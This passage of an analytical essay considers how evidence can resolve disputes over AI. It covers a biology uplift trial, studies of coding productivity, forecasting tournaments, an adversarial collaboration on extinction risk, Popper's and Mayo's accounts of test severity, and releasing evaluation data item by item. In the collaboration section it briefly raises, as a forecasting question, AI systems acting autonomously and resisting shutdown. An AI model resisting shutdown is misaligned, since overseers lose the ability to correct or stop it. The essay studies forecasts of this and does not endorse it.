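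Both sides of the earlier dispute got details wrong. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was thought to require skill learned from a mentor. The models were least useful in a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, where they often gave wrong information. This was a failure of knowledge, which the benchmarks had suggested was a strength of the models.

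The same sort of help made a large difference on computer-based biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in a laboratory may be unable to tell when a model is wrong, or may not know how to use it well. Forty per cent of the participants with AI, for instance, never uploaded a picture. But those who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

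Parry and colleagues asked forecasters, before and after they saw the trial's results, for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so conformity may partly explain the agreement.

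### More code, slightly more software

Software shows a similar gap between activity and results. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

An enthusiast could cite the 180% as proof that AI makes programmers far more productive, and a sceptic could cite the 30% as proof that it mostly doesn't. If they stop using the word "productive", they may accept both figures but still disagree about why they differ. If activity rose by the full 180%, activity per release more than doubled. Each release might contain more, programmers might be writing code that never reaches a user, or the same product might now take more code. If the first explanation is right, each release should have more new features, which somebody could count.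 The flat downloads are only weak evidence against it, because people may have no use for more software however good it is.

In a 2025 trial, Joel Becker and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did on their own open-source projects. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to how current tools affect speed. It is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time they saved.

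### Bringing opponents together

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration as a project in which scientists on opposite sides design decisive tests together. One such project in 2023 examined the risk that AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. Eleven people worried about this risk and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

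Both groups' estimates changed very little. The median went from 25% to 20% in the worried group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing public and political attention to AI risk, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement.

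One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could act autonomously and resist being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points. No test result due by 2030 was likely to bring the two sides to agreement, because they disagreed mainly about what would happen later and how fast the world usually changes. When the organisers asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the original gap therefore came from the deadline and the type of harm that the original question specified.

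Forecasting tournaments require less cooperation. In 2022, 169 people took part in one about threats to humanity, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress on benchmarks such as MMLU, and that superforecasters underestimated it most.

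Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, but in the biology trial most overestimated how well novices would do with AI. Superforecasters came closest, with median predictions of 16% with AI and 8% without, while virologists predicted 40% and 30%, though the groups were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance. Even someone who predicted next year's benchmark scores exactly could be badly wrong about what they will mean for people's work.

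Some panels now ask about such consequences directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a panel forecasts how AI will affect AI research, because some experts expect AI-driven improvements to cause an explosion in capabilities. When a question resolves, readers will be able to see whose expectations were closer.

Opponents seldom get this far. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, two fields that often disagree about which risks matter. It classed 95.4% as disengaged from the tensions between the fields and only 59 as serious attempts to bridge them, which could include structured debates and joint testing. The 95.4% figure overstates the reluctance to engage, because a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason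 to mention the other field. Both figures also depend on an AI model's classification of the papers.

### Does registering a prediction make a test more severe?

The biology trial had a registered main outcome. Many people cite Popper to defend registration, arguing that it lets others judge how severe a test was. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, argues that this misreads Popper.

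Popper measured the severity of a test as

*p*(*e*, *hb*) / *p*(*e*, *b*)

where the numerator is the probability of the evidence *e* given the hypothesis *h* and background knowledge *b*, and the denominator is its probability given the background knowledge alone. If a result has a probability of 0.8 on the hypothesis and 0.2 without it, the severity is 4, whether the researcher thought of the hypothesis before the experiment or after it. Popper did ask for sincere attempts at refutation. But Rubin explains that he meant choosing evidence that would otherwise be improbable, and a serious rival theory that predicts something else. Readers can judge both from the published argument. Popper expected scientists to be biased towards their own theories and relied on their colleagues to criticise them.

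Mayo's severity is different because it depends on everything the researcher did. Trying several analyses makes a false alarm more likely, just as running several benchmarks makes a high score more likely, and a registered plan helps reveal when researchers have done this. Rubin accepts that registration can help on Mayo's account, but only if researchers keep to the plan. If they may depart from it for good reasons that depend on the data, nobody can say how often they would do so in repeated experiments, so the true rate of false alarms is unknown.

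The biology team departed from its plan by lowering the pass mark for one of the three core tasks after the trial ended. Rubin's objection has less force here because the people analysing the data did not yet know which participants had used AI. If AI made no difference, a change they made without that knowledge could not make the trial more likely to find an effect by mistake, so blinding gave the protection that a strict plan would otherwise have had to provide.

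Rubin seems right about Popper's formula, but registration still makes Popper's rule about changed definitions easier to enforce. If the enthusiast and the sceptic in the puzzle example had not recorded their thresholds, each could later remember expecting a fall of about 12 points.

Popper's reliance on critics also assumes that they can see the evidence. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every question, the exact prompt, the model's response and its score, not just an average. Its researchers have built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. With such data, an outsider can look for faulty questions or apply a different scoring rule without running the models again. Schaeffer and colleagues could re-score one of Google's model families because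 BIG-bench had made the outputs available. Critics of *GSM-Symbolic* had no such access to its questions containing irrelevant details.

The usual objection is that published questions leak into training data. The paper argues that this risk is manageable compared with the harm of relying on claims that nobody can check, and it calls for release only where legal and ethical. Tests of dangerous knowledge are a harder case. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but they found that developers also withheld harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores.

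### Where testing runs out

A determined person can always defend an interpretation by adding a new auxiliary assumption. After the biology trial, someone could say that newer models, better-trained users or a longer trial would have shown a large effect. By Popper's rule, each of these assumptions is acceptable if it comes with a prediction. When Parry and colleagues asked for forecasts of a repeat trial, the median for the group with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so anyone who expects a large effect soon has specific figures that a new result would need to exceed. Ho and Berg's caveats came before the results, so they were not added to explain the results away. But they allowed for errors in both directions, which would have left room for doubt whatever the trial had found.

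One side may also accept a stand-in for what it cares about, then reject it after losing. The trial was a stand-in because its participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Parry and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by asking forecasters how much the stand-in mattered to them. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently thought that a fivefold effect in the laboratory would matter, but that an outbreak depends on much more than laboratory skill.

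The models in a test can also become outdated before it ends. METR counts four new frontier models that appeared during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and by the time the results came out, people were worried about newer models. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on each new model. Each trial would then add evidence on how well benchmark scores predict success in the laboratory, even after its models were obsolete. Trials every six months would be too slow for a model whose developer has published its weights, because nobody can withdraw it if the next trial goes badly.

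Experiments cannot settle differences of value. Two people may both put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.2% and still disagree about whether that justifies delaying a useful model. In the 2023 collaboration, many of the sceptics thought their own low estimates of the risk from AI were worryingly high. Some of them might therefore have supported the same precautions as their opponents, even though their probability estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

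Finally, there may be no further fact that settles which interpretation is right. If Davidson and Dennett are right about minds, "it reasons" and "it matches patterns" could each fit everything a model would ever do. The two sides would then fail at the second step of the procedure, because no case would separate their readings. But they would also fail there if such a case existed and they had not thought of it. This happened in the dispute about sudden abilities, until somebody changed the scoring rule.
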